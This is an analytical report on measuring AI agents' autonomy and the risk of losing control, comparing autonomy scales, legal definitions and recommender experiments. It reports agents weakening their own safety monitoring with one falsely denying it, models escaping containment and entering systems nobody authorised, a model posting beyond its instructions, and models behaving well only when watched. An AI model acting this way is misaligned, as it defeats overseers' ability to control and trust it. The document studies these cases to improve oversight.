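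If Ana approves every payment without reading it, her level 4 agent has as much discretion in practice as a level 5 agent. The level still describes her permissions correctly, because she can refuse a payment. Feng and colleagues list this "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at level 4. They add that a misaligned agent could exploit a disengaged user to get risky actions approved.

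### Are the levels meant to measure danger?

A defender of the five levels could reply that they exist to help people design agents and describe them to users, which is mostly how Feng and colleagues present them. Ana can learn from a "level 4" label that the agent will ask before doing anything consequential, which is worth knowing even if she can't tell how many choices each request contains.

They also give an example in which the level is a poor guide to danger. A level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a level 4 agent fails unless its user clicks "approve". A safety framework based on whether each agent can earn money alone might rate only the level 5 agent as dangerous, even though the level 4 agent poses a similar risk once its user clicks.

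This is a good defence of the levels as a vocabulary, but people also use them to decide how strictly to treat an agent. Feng and colleagues themselves suggest that agents certified at levels 4 and 5 might need more rigorous tests of their long-term planning. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' internally built agents into risk tiers, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance as the level rises. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk increases with each level of their scale, so they never offered it as a neutral vocabulary.

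Even as descriptions, the levels cover only an agent and its immediate user. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that this user may not be the person who chose the agent's level, benefits from it or answers for the results. Ana's travel department could choose level 4 to save staff time, and Ana would be responsible for spotting the 6 a.m. flight.

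## Which measure best tracks the risk of losing control?

Scope is usually a better guide than discretion or unsupervised time to how much harm an agent's ordinary mistakes could do. It is a worse guide when an agent can get access that nobody gave it, as some of OpenAI's agents did in 2026. But a harmful mistake isn't necessarily a loss of control, and published definitions differ on where loss of control begins.

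### What counts as losing control?

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries, sets a demanding standard for loss of control. Its 2025 edition described AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says systems could come to operate outside anyone's control if they become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. Computer Weekly reported that the experts judged AI systems not yet capable of this. They published that judgment in February 2026, months before OpenAI's incidents.

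The EU's definition is much broader. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to comply with the EU AI Act, covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition could apply to a model with a working off-switch if people could not reliably get it to follow instructions. It could also apply if they regained control an hour later. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to always assess loss of control and three other risks.

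California's law on frontier AI, *California SB 53* (2025), adds a minimum amount of harm. A "catastrophic risk" has to involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of the things listed in an analysis for the California State Assembly. These include evading the control of its developer or user, and acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder or theft if a person did it. A model could meet the supervision condition without evading anyone if its owner left it alone.

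The law requires developers to report some much smaller incidents. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, found that the EU's definition of loss of control and the 2025 safety report's conflict even for AI systems already on the market. An agent that deletes a database against its instructions arguably meets the EU's definition, because people have failed to "reliably direct" it, but not the safety report's, because they can easily regain control. Stix and colleagues think the EU did not intend to include such cases,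 because its code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, with a significant impact on the EU market. They also quote a bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal under which any system operating beyond the scope its operators intended would count as a loss of control.

The deletion of PocketOS's database shows how far apart these definitions are.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the PocketOS deletion count? |
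|---|---|---|
| **International AI Safety Report, 2025** | Systems outside anyone's control, with no clear way back | No |
| **EU code, read literally** | People unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes |
| **EU code, as Stix and colleagues read it** | The same, with a significant impact on the EU market | No |
| **SB 53, catastrophic risk** | More than 50 people or $1 billion, and a condition such as evading control | No |
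| **SB 53, reportable incident** | For example, an injury or deliberate evasion of safeguards | Probably not |
| **Hawley–Blumenthal bill** | For example, operating beyond the intended scope | Yes |

### Three degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to sort these cases by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate the economic cost of 12. They graded each of the 12 on *severity* (how many people it affects and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

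A *deviation* does limited harm and is easy to contain. For example, a user told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it bought something without asking. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control. They set the upper limit on a deviation's harm at about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance.

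In a *bounded loss of control*, the damage is severe, and containing it is difficult but possible. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but recovery is slow. In a *strict loss of control*, the harm is permanent and affects everyone, such as human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

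Persistence distinguishes a loss of control from an expensive accident, but the Playbook's chart doesn't show the difference, because the researchers had no separate data on persistence and used the same cost estimate for both axes. If an agent copied itself onto a thousand computers around the world and then did nothing for a month, and nobody could remove it, the cost so far might be a few thousand dollars. Judged by cost, this would be a deviation, even though people had already lost control of the agent. Stix and colleagues recognise this difficulty and call loss of control a "creeping problem", because people may be unable to tell when it happened and the damage may come much later.

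The $1.4 billion boundary also has weak support. Stix and colleagues argue that writers use "loss of control" only for larger disasters, because even the cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion. But people who write AI disaster scenarios have little reason to describe small ones.

### Limiting what surrounds the model

Stix and colleagues recommend reducing the risk by controlling three things outside the model. The *deployment context* is what people use a system for and where. *Affordances* are its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and *permissions* are its authorisations to use them. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule appointments. The hospital is part of the deployment context, a connection to the patient database is an affordance, and a rule that the agent may change appointments but not prescriptions is a permission.

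Before connecting the agent, the hospital would ask whether the setting is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to other systems. It would then ask whether the agent needs each affordance, and what else that affordance would make possible. An agent that needs only names and times should not have access to the whole database. Finally, the hospital would give the agent the fewest permissions that let it do the job. Stix and colleagues add that a future system might manipulate staff into granting it more permissions.

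Most of this concerns scope. Permissions also concern unsupervised time, because Stix and colleagues want the hospital to weigh the benefits of less human oversight against its risks. None of the three is mainly about discretion.

The Playbook's recommendations leave out capability and *propensity*, meaning what a system tends to do when it has the chance. Stix and colleagues consider a framework based on these two measures "intuitive and ideal", but not yet practical. Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities and propensities could cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, or how much of each would be dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a research problem. Organisations can restrict a system's access before these questions are settled, as a hospital would by disconnecting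 a database.

Limiting access also helps regardless of what causes the failure. Stix and colleagues think a loss of control could begin with misalignment or with a "pure malfunction", in which a system that has no bad goals goes wrong. Even if researchers solved alignment, a system with enough access could do great damage by accident.

### An illustrative model

A simple formula can show how the three measures might combine. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on real agents.

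expected harm between checks = n × q × s × (1 − r)

Here n is the number of actions the system takes before the next effective check, and q is the chance that an action is one people would not accept. The severity s is the harm such an action would do given the system's access, and r is the chance that someone can undo it. Unsupervised time mostly affects n, discretion affects q, and scope affects s.

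Suppose one agent sorts a company's archived files overnight and another handles its payments over lunch, with severity in thousands of dollars.

| | Archive agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions (n)** | 10,000 | 500 |
| **Chance of a bad action (q)** | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| **Severity (s)** | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| **Expected harm before recovery (n × q × s)** | 1 | 500 |

At five seconds per action, the archive agent runs for about 14 hours and the payments agent for 42 minutes. Judged by time alone, the archive agent looks 20 times as risky. But its expected harm is $1,000, compared with $500,000 for the payments agent. If nobody could undo the archive agent's mistakes, the company would have to recover 99.8% of the losses the payments agent caused to make the two equally harmful.

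The numbers are invented, but scope matters so much for a general reason. When several factors multiply, the one that varies most between systems has the most influence on their ranking. An agent might take between one and 10,000 actions between effective checks, and its error rate might be between one in 10,000 and one in ten. A single bad action might cost from $10 for misfiling a receipt to $100 million for deleting a company's only copy of its data. On these guesses, the cost of a bad action varies by a factor of ten million, the number of actions by 10,000, and the error rate by 1,000.

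Scope doesn't help rank systems that all have the same access. If a company runs 20 identical coding agents on the same database, it is more useful to compare how long each one runs without a check and how vague its instructions are.

#### Does discretion make mistakes more likely?

Discretion is the least reliable proxy of the three because more of it can lower q. An agent that must pay every invoice it receives has almost no discretion, and will pay a fraudster who sends one. An agent that may query suspicious invoices has more discretion and might make fewer bad payments, depending on how well it judges the invoices. An assessor who knows only that an agent has wide discretion therefore can't tell whether its q is high or low.

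#### Can longer runs make each action riskier?

The formula may understate the importance of time, because q could rise during a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them on this helped. If the chance of a bad action rose in proportion to the number of actions already taken, doubling the length of a run would quadruple the expected number of bad actions.

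OpenAI found that a long run can also lead to an outcome nobody would approve even when each step looks acceptable. For example, an AI might be allowed to open a confidential file and to post summaries on a public website, but not to post a summary of that file. An assessor who estimated q separately for each action would miss this problem. OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it.

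#### What does "recovery" mean?

Undoing an action does not always undo its effects. OpenAI told a long-running model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model also published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, a faster way to train a small language model, and several used it in their own work. This did little harm, but the harm would have been greater if the model had published customers' passwords.

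Recovery also explains why a measure that tracks expected harm well can miss the early part of a loss of control. The formula assumes that there will be another effective check. If people can no longer stop a system, that check never comes, so n keeps growing and r may fall towards zero. The payments agent's expected harm is large, but its owner can switch it off after lunch. Nobody can switch off the agent that copied itself onto a thousand computers, even though it has done much less damage so far.

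### A system that chooses its moment

The formula treats bad actions as if they happened at random, but a misaligned system might choose when to misbehave.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions. A bad action would cost $1 in 999 of those cases and $10,000 in the other, a transfer of a company's savings. If the agent goes wrong at random once in every 1,000 actions, the expected harm is about $11. If it goes wrong only once and chooses the transfer, the harm is $10,000. The rate of bad actions, q, is 0.001 in both cases, but the harm is about 900 times greater when the agent chooses when to go wrong.

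A system might also behave well only when it believes someone is watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it thinks people are watching, but does so in one action out of 100 when it thinks they aren't. Testers who watched 10,000 actions would estimate q as zero, but a customer who left the model alone for 500 actions should expect about five bad ones.

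For a system like this, unsupervised time matters more than the formula suggests, because it increases both n and q. Checking at unpredictable times would help more than checking more often, because a system that expected an hourly check would have 59 minutes to misbehave and cover its tracks.

### A system that gains access nobody gave it

Scope can also mislead if an assessor measures only the access people meant to grant. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and that they were running with reduced safeguards so that researchers could test the full extent of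 their cyber abilities. As at PocketOS, a list of the models' intended access would have included only a test environment.

eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations during evaluations.

#### The case for measuring capability and propensity

These failures support the companies' practice of basing thresholds on capability. If a model can break out of its environment, its permissions don't limit the harm it can do, so an assessor needs to know how good it is at breaking out. The assessor also needs to know the model's propensity to try, because the ability to break out does harm only if the model uses it.

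Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) examined OpenAI's Critical capability threshold, which a model reaches if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July, experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models might already have passed the company's red lines, but OpenAI did not place Astra at the Critical level until September 1. The threshold covered the right danger, but it could have prevented the harm only if OpenAI had applied it before the models broke out.

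#### The reply

The Playbook answers that people can limit access now, while researchers still disagree about which capabilities and propensities to measure. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this. The company tested the model before allowing limited internal use, but staff then saw failures the tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

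OpenAI did learn something about the model's propensities by watching it in use. It built new tests from the incidents and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but a failure that has already happened is easier to catch than one nobody has thought of.

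The Playbook's reply is convincing about propensity, which is very hard to measure in a system that may behave differently during tests, but less so about capability. Limiting access works only if the system cannot get around the limits, which depends on its capability. If a weak coding model is confined to a sealed test folder, an assessor can infer a lot about its scope, but much less if the model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software. An assessor therefore has to know something about a system's capability before trusting any estimate of its scope.

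### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

Three of OpenAI's incidents from 2026 test the measures in different ways.

#### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The model had been working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

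EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the responsible agency on September 10, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found evidence in officials' emails and texts that some of the later delay was within the government.

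A grade based on the task would probably have indicated low risk, since looking up health statistics sounds harmless. Scope is a better guide to what went wrong, but only if it includes the files the model could reach by breaking in. The harm seems to have been small because of what was in those files. If they had contained patients' records, the harm could have been far greater with the same discretion and running time.

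The model did not run for 84 days, and OpenAI may have noticed the breach long before it told anyone. But Services Australia, which runs the portal, was in the best position to fix it and work out what the model had seen. A measure of unsupervised time that stopped counting when OpenAI noticed the breach would leave out the delay that angered the Australian government.

California's reporting deadlines might not have helped. The model injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it fell into another reportable category, such as evading safeguards. Any report would have gone to California's emergency services office, which is not responsible for an Australian health portal.

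#### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were only trying too hard to finish their work, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

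Discretion is the most informative measure here, because the agents decided for themselves what their instructions allowed. An assessor could have found the problem by asking who decided that the monitoring could be weaker. Scope also matters, because an agent without access to the monitoring system could have misinterpreted its instructions in the same way but could not have acted on the mistake.

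These cases also expose a weakness in the formula. Its four factors are not independent, and an agent can change some of them while it works. Weakening a monitor may do no harm by itself, so its severity looks close to zero. But it makes every later action less likely to receive an effective check, which increases n, and it may leave people less time to repair any damage, which reduces r. A false denial makes this worse if the person who asked believes it.

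An agent's motive has limited bearing on this analysis, because switching off a monitor leaves the same gap in supervision whether the monitor was in the way or the agent wanted to hide something. Motive does affect what is likely to happen next, because only an agent with something to hide would be waiting to use the gap.

#### The research model that reached the internet

On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to prevent it. A kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It had already paused some frontier training in August. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to do the same.

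The model's permitted scope did not change on September 20, but its actual scope grew from one training environment to some part of the internet. A long run inside the environment would have been much less worrying than a few minutes outside it. Time still mattered because the kill switch failed, which gave the model longer to act after people wanted it to stop.

Of the three incidents, this one best fits the EU's definition of loss of control, because for a while people could not reliably shut the model down. It does not fit the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control. By the Playbook's standards, both this incident and the Medicare breach were deviations, since neither came close to costing $1.4 billion. That label may be right for the damage, but it gives little indication of how near the model came to something worse.

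Both the Medicare breach and the September incident involved research models that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its policy for complying with the Californian and EU rules, mainly covers models it has deployed externally. It also covers some internal use, for risks from models circumventing oversight.

### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

After the September pause, OpenAI resumed frontier training with no live internet access, and it now has its strongest models continually test the containment. Removing internet access reduces scope, and the tests measure whether the models can exceed that scope.

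The company also built a central system for halting models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every job in which a research model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the model, which may be long after it did something wrong. Before that, a monitor has to raise an alert and someone has to respond. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's responders would pause a model's activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. An agent that takes an action every five seconds could take 360 actions in those 30 minutes and seven more before the halt took effect. OpenAI said it was working towards automatic shutdown for severe problems,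 which would remove most of that delay.

A halt that takes 35 seconds to take effect can be too slow, since the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. The coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds would still have deleted roughly 16,000 of them if someone had decided to stop it as soon as it began. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model can reach in that time, so a company that relies on its halt system still has to limit scope.

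Faster detection also takes more computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring increases its computing needs by about 20%. A company could reduce this by monitoring only the models with dangerous access, but it would have to be confident that the others could not gain that access themselves.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill still in committee in early September, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents. Such an order would depend on the company having a working off-switch, which OpenAI did not have on September 20.

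Halting a model reduces n but does not improve r. If OpenAI had stopped the Medicare model within 35 seconds of its first unauthorised access, the model would have opened fewer files, but Services Australia would still have needed to know which files it had read.

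## Can a recommender and an agent share one scale?

A video recommender only ranks videos, but it may do so for 100 million people, and nobody reviews its choices one by one. A coding agent can take many more kinds of action but usually affects far fewer people. Putting both on one scale requires weighing these differences against each other, which is hard to do, as the oldest well-known scale shows.

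### Ten levels for one decision

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied how people and computers could share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Their scale has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The original table fills three pages, and later writers usually condense it.

| Level | What the computer does | A present-day example |
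|---|---|---|
| **1** | Offers no help | A plain text editor |
| **2** | Offers a complete set of options | An alphabetical list of every video on a site |
| **3** | Narrows the options to a few | A home page with 20 videos |
| **4** | Suggests one option | A coding agent proposes a command for the user to run |
| **5** | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A coding agent asks before running a command |
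| **6** | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The next video plays after a five-second countdown |
| **7** | Acts, then always informs the person | A coding agent edits a file and reports the change |
| **8** | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | A coding agent keeps a log that the user can open |
| **9** | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | A coding agent reports only the problems it considers important |
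| **10** | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | A system changes its own settings and accepts no instructions |

The lower levels mostly measure discretion. From level 7 upwards, the computer always acts without permission, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out, which affects unsupervised time. The levels don't measure scope, so a program that picks a font could have the same level as one that picks a missile's target.

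A coding agent is fairly easy to place on the scale. It is at level 5 while it asks permission for each command, and moves to level 7 or 8 when its user turns on automatic approval.

The recommender has two plausible levels. Suppose Leila opens a video site and sees 20 videos out of ten million. If the decision is what Leila will watch, the recommender is at level 3, because it narrows the options and she chooses. If the decision is which 20 videos she will see, it is at level 8 or above, because it decides without her approval and does not tell her about the 9,999,980 videos it left out. Both levels are correct because the scale applies to one decision at a time, and the recommender selects the 20 videos before Leila chooses among them.

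### Grading four functions separately

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later divided the scale by grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A system can be highly automated in one function and barely automated in another.

| Function | Video recommender | Coding agent with automatic approval |
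|---|---|---|
| **Gathering information** | High. It records what each person watches and skips. | High. It chooses which files to read. |
| **Analysing information** | High. It predicts what each person will watch. | High. It works out what is causing a bug. |
| **Deciding** | High for what appears on the page, low for what the person watches | High. It chooses which fix to make. |
| **Acting** | High for displaying videos, low for playing them unless autoplay is on | High. It edits files and runs commands. |

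This describes the recommender much better than a single level does, since it shows which work the system does and which it leaves to Leila. But it can make the recommender look safer than it is, if people assume that automating information is less risky than automating action.

That assumption suits some workplaces. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended reliable, high-level automation for gathering, combining and presenting information, and for helping controllers make decisions. Controllers can check a suggestion with the pilots, and everyone wants to keep the aircraft apart. But Leila can't easily check what the recommender left out, and the company may want her to watch for longer than she would like. Any influence the recommender has on her comes mostly from presenting information, which is one of the functions the report recommended automating.

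### One kind of action, ten billion choices

If each of the site's 100 million users sees 100 recommendations a day, the recommender makes ten billion choices a day. A person who spent five seconds checking each choice would need almost 1,600 years to check them all. At the same rate, checking a coding agent that took 1,000 actions in a day would take about 83 minutes.

Almost none of the ten billion choices matters by itself, but their combined effect could be harmful. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of harm as systemic and delayed. It cites evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, although no individual rent the algorithm suggested need have looked alarming. On the video site, raising the share of angry videos by one percentage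 point would show people 100 million more of them every day.

Leila's own choices are only a limited check. She can skip a bad video, which is an effective check on one recommendation. But if months of recommendations gradually change her tastes, she will judge new videos by the changed tastes and may see nothing wrong. The company's engineers might notice the change in data about all its users, if they measure something other than viewing time.

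The recommender's scope therefore depends heavily on whether recommendations change people. If they do, its scope includes what millions of people later want and do. Otherwise, it is still large but consists mostly of what people see and how they spend an evening.

### Experiments on systems that change their users

#### A simulated news site

A recommender can get better at predicting clicks by learning more about its users, or by changing who its users are and what they like until their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second method in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* means a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. Such a change isn't always bad. For example, a collision alarm causes one when a driver hears it and brakes.

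The researchers first tested learning systems on a simple prediction problem. A system had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the most accurate prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became less variable on the next step, and so easier to predict. A system could therefore give up some accuracy now to gain accuracy later, which the researchers did not want it to do.

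Systems with ordinary training almost never gave up present accuracy for future accuracy. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings. With large populations, the learners often made that trade-off, even though their stated goal was the same.

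A simulated news site came next. At each step a user arrived, a small neural network chose which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicked on something. Seeing a topic at the top always increased interest in it among users of that type. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, using 20 learners for population-based training. This training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. When the researchers compared systems at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the opportunity to change their audience.

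They also tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the small tests but failed on the simulated news site.

Krueger and colleagues stress that they programmed the simulated users' interests to change, so the experiment is no evidence that real readers change. It does show that a new training method can increase a recommender's effect on its users while its only permitted action, choosing the top article, stays the same. An assessor who looked only at permissions would have missed this increase.

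#### Planning for long-term engagement

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders that pursue immediate engagement with ones that plan for longer-term engagement. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences they expected the site to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

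To test whether a company could detect this without reading anyone's mind, the researchers trained a model of the users on 7,500 histories of ten steps each, which recorded only what the site had shown and what users had chosen. They used another 2,500 histories to check the model's predictions. They also evaluated the recommenders directly, using the true preferences that a simulation makes available. Each recommender received three scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories:

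- **Engagement:** how well the chosen items matched the user's preferences at the time.
- **Initial fit:** how well the same items matched the preferences the user started with.
- **Natural fit:** how well they matched the preferences the user would have developed if the site had made random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Initial fit | Natural fit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate engagement** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
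| **Long-term engagement** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| **Long-term, trained on all three scores** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items people chose no longer suited the preferences they had started with, or the ones they would have developed with random recommendations. This recommender did best of the three on engagement, the usual commercial measure, but worst on the combined measure.

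Training on all three scores largely fixed this in the simulation. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30% compared with the other long-term recommender, which left engagement lower than even the recommender that never planned ahead achieved. A company paid by the minute of viewing would have a strong reason not to train its recommender this way. The learned model of users ranked the recommenders in the same order as the true preferences did, which is promising for companies that want to test a recommender before releasing it.

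Carroll and colleagues set up their simulation so that changing people's preferences would be rewarded, and they caution that the results may not carry over to real users. Random recommendations are also only a rough stand-in for how tastes would develop without a recommender. However, Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders trained by *reinforcement learning*, a method that can optimise for long-term rewards.

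#### An audit of Twitter's feed

Researchers studying a real feed can't observe people's true preferences, so they ask narrower questions. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's feed without the company's help. In February 2023, they collected the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users, along with the posts each user would have seen in a feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed. The users answered questions about both sets.

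Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest posts. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's choices and 38% of the latest posts. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the latest ones.

This is good evidence that the algorithm changed what people saw and how they felt immediately afterwards. It doesn't show that their interests had shifted months later, which is what the two simulations were about. The audit also describes Twitter in early 2023, and the site has changed since.

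An assessor can be confident about a recommender's reach, meaning how many people see its choices, but much less confident about its lasting influence on those people. Recording the two separately would keep readers from trusting a guess about influence just because reach was measured well.

### Reasons to use one scale

A regulator with 20 inspectors and 2,000 AI systems has to decide which to inspect first. A single scale for recommenders and agents would let it rank them all in a way the public could understand. It would also discourage companies from trying to avoid scrutiny by arguing that a recommender is not an agent.

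Chan and colleagues offer the best support for this approach, because they treat *agency* as a matter of degree. They identify four characteristics that tend to increase it:

- **Underspecification:** people give the system a goal without specifying how to achieve it.
- **Directness of impact:** the system affects the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** the system acts as if it had a measurable objective.
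- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another, or it makes predictions far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system takes only a topic and does the rest. Many systems fall between those two, and it would be odd to pick one point and call everything above it an agent.

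This works well for comparing recommenders. If a company switches its recommender's goal from immediate to long-term engagement, the recommender gains agency on this account, even though Leila's screen looks the same. This fits the simulation, in which the recommender that planned ahead changed its users most.

Chan and colleagues prefer the term "agency" to "autonomy" because many factory robots are highly autonomous but affect little beyond the product they are making, and so have no agency in the paper's sense. They think autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact and overlaps somewhat with the other three characteristics.

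However, they do not say how much each characteristic counts. In their account, more of each characteristic means more agency, especially in combination, but this is not enough to determine whether a recommender or a coding agent has more. The recommender may plan further ahead than a coding agent that finishes its work in ten minutes, but the coding agent affects files directly, while the recommender's effects often depend on someone choosing to click.

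The EU AI Act also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy", and it lists recommendations among the outputs such a system may produce. A recital, which explains the law's intentions, describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. Both a recommender and a coding agent fit the Act's definition.

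The Act uses one phrase to cover both systems, but lawmakers never numbered the levels of autonomy. They didn't need to, because the phrase helps determine whether the law covers a system at all, while the strictness of the rules depends mostly on other things, such as what people use the system for. A single concept of autonomy can therefore help define which systems a law covers without ranking them.

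### Reasons to keep a profile

The alternative is a *profile*, which gives a system a separate grade on each measure. Robotics researchers adopted this idea long before language models could use tools. A working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began meeting in 2003, with more than 20 government organisations at its first workshop. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out the results. ALFUS has three axes:

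- **Mission complexity:** how difficult the task is.
- **Environmental complexity:** how difficult the surroundings are.
- **Human independence:** how little the system relies on people.

The group first called its central concept "levels of autonomy", then renamed it "Contextual Autonomous Capability". The new name is clumsy but more accurate. A robot that crosses an empty warehouse without help might need constant help in a forest, so its independence means little without a stated task and place. Falconer, an employee of the software company Confluent, applies the same idea to AI agents in an essay for VentureBeat. He considers an agent that sorts files in one folder less autonomous than one that does complex work across the open internet, even if people supervise both equally closely.

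ALFUS still allows for a single level. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* describes it as a model for combining several measurements into a level, not as a test in itself. Anyone combining the three axes has to deal with how they overlap and how to weight them, and Huang and colleagues include sections on both problems.

Its axes also suit a recommender badly, because none of them measures how much a system can affect. A robot searching the rubble of a collapsed building would score high for environmental complexity, even if it could affect only the one person trapped inside. A recommender runs on orderly servers and performs one well-defined task, so it might score low on two of the three axes while reaching 100 million people.

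Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come closer to including scope. They grade agents on four dimensions:

- **Autonomy:** how far the agent can act without external direction or control.
- **Efficacy:** roughly, how much it can change in its environment.
- **Goal complexity:** how complicated the goals are that it can pursue.
- **Generality:** how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

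They use these dimensions to profile four very different systems: the Go program AlphaGo, the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and a Waymo taxi. AlphaGo shows why a profile helps. It beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else, so a single grade that averaged its skill and its range would misrepresent both.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a regulator without such gradations may apply the same rules to very different agents, burdening some unnecessarily and leaving others with too little oversight. This is a good argument for having several measures. But their autonomy dimension adapts the driving levels, so it still combines how much an agent decides with how closely people direct it. None of their four examples is a recommender, and their efficacy dimension would need to cover influence on people's later choices to describe one properly.

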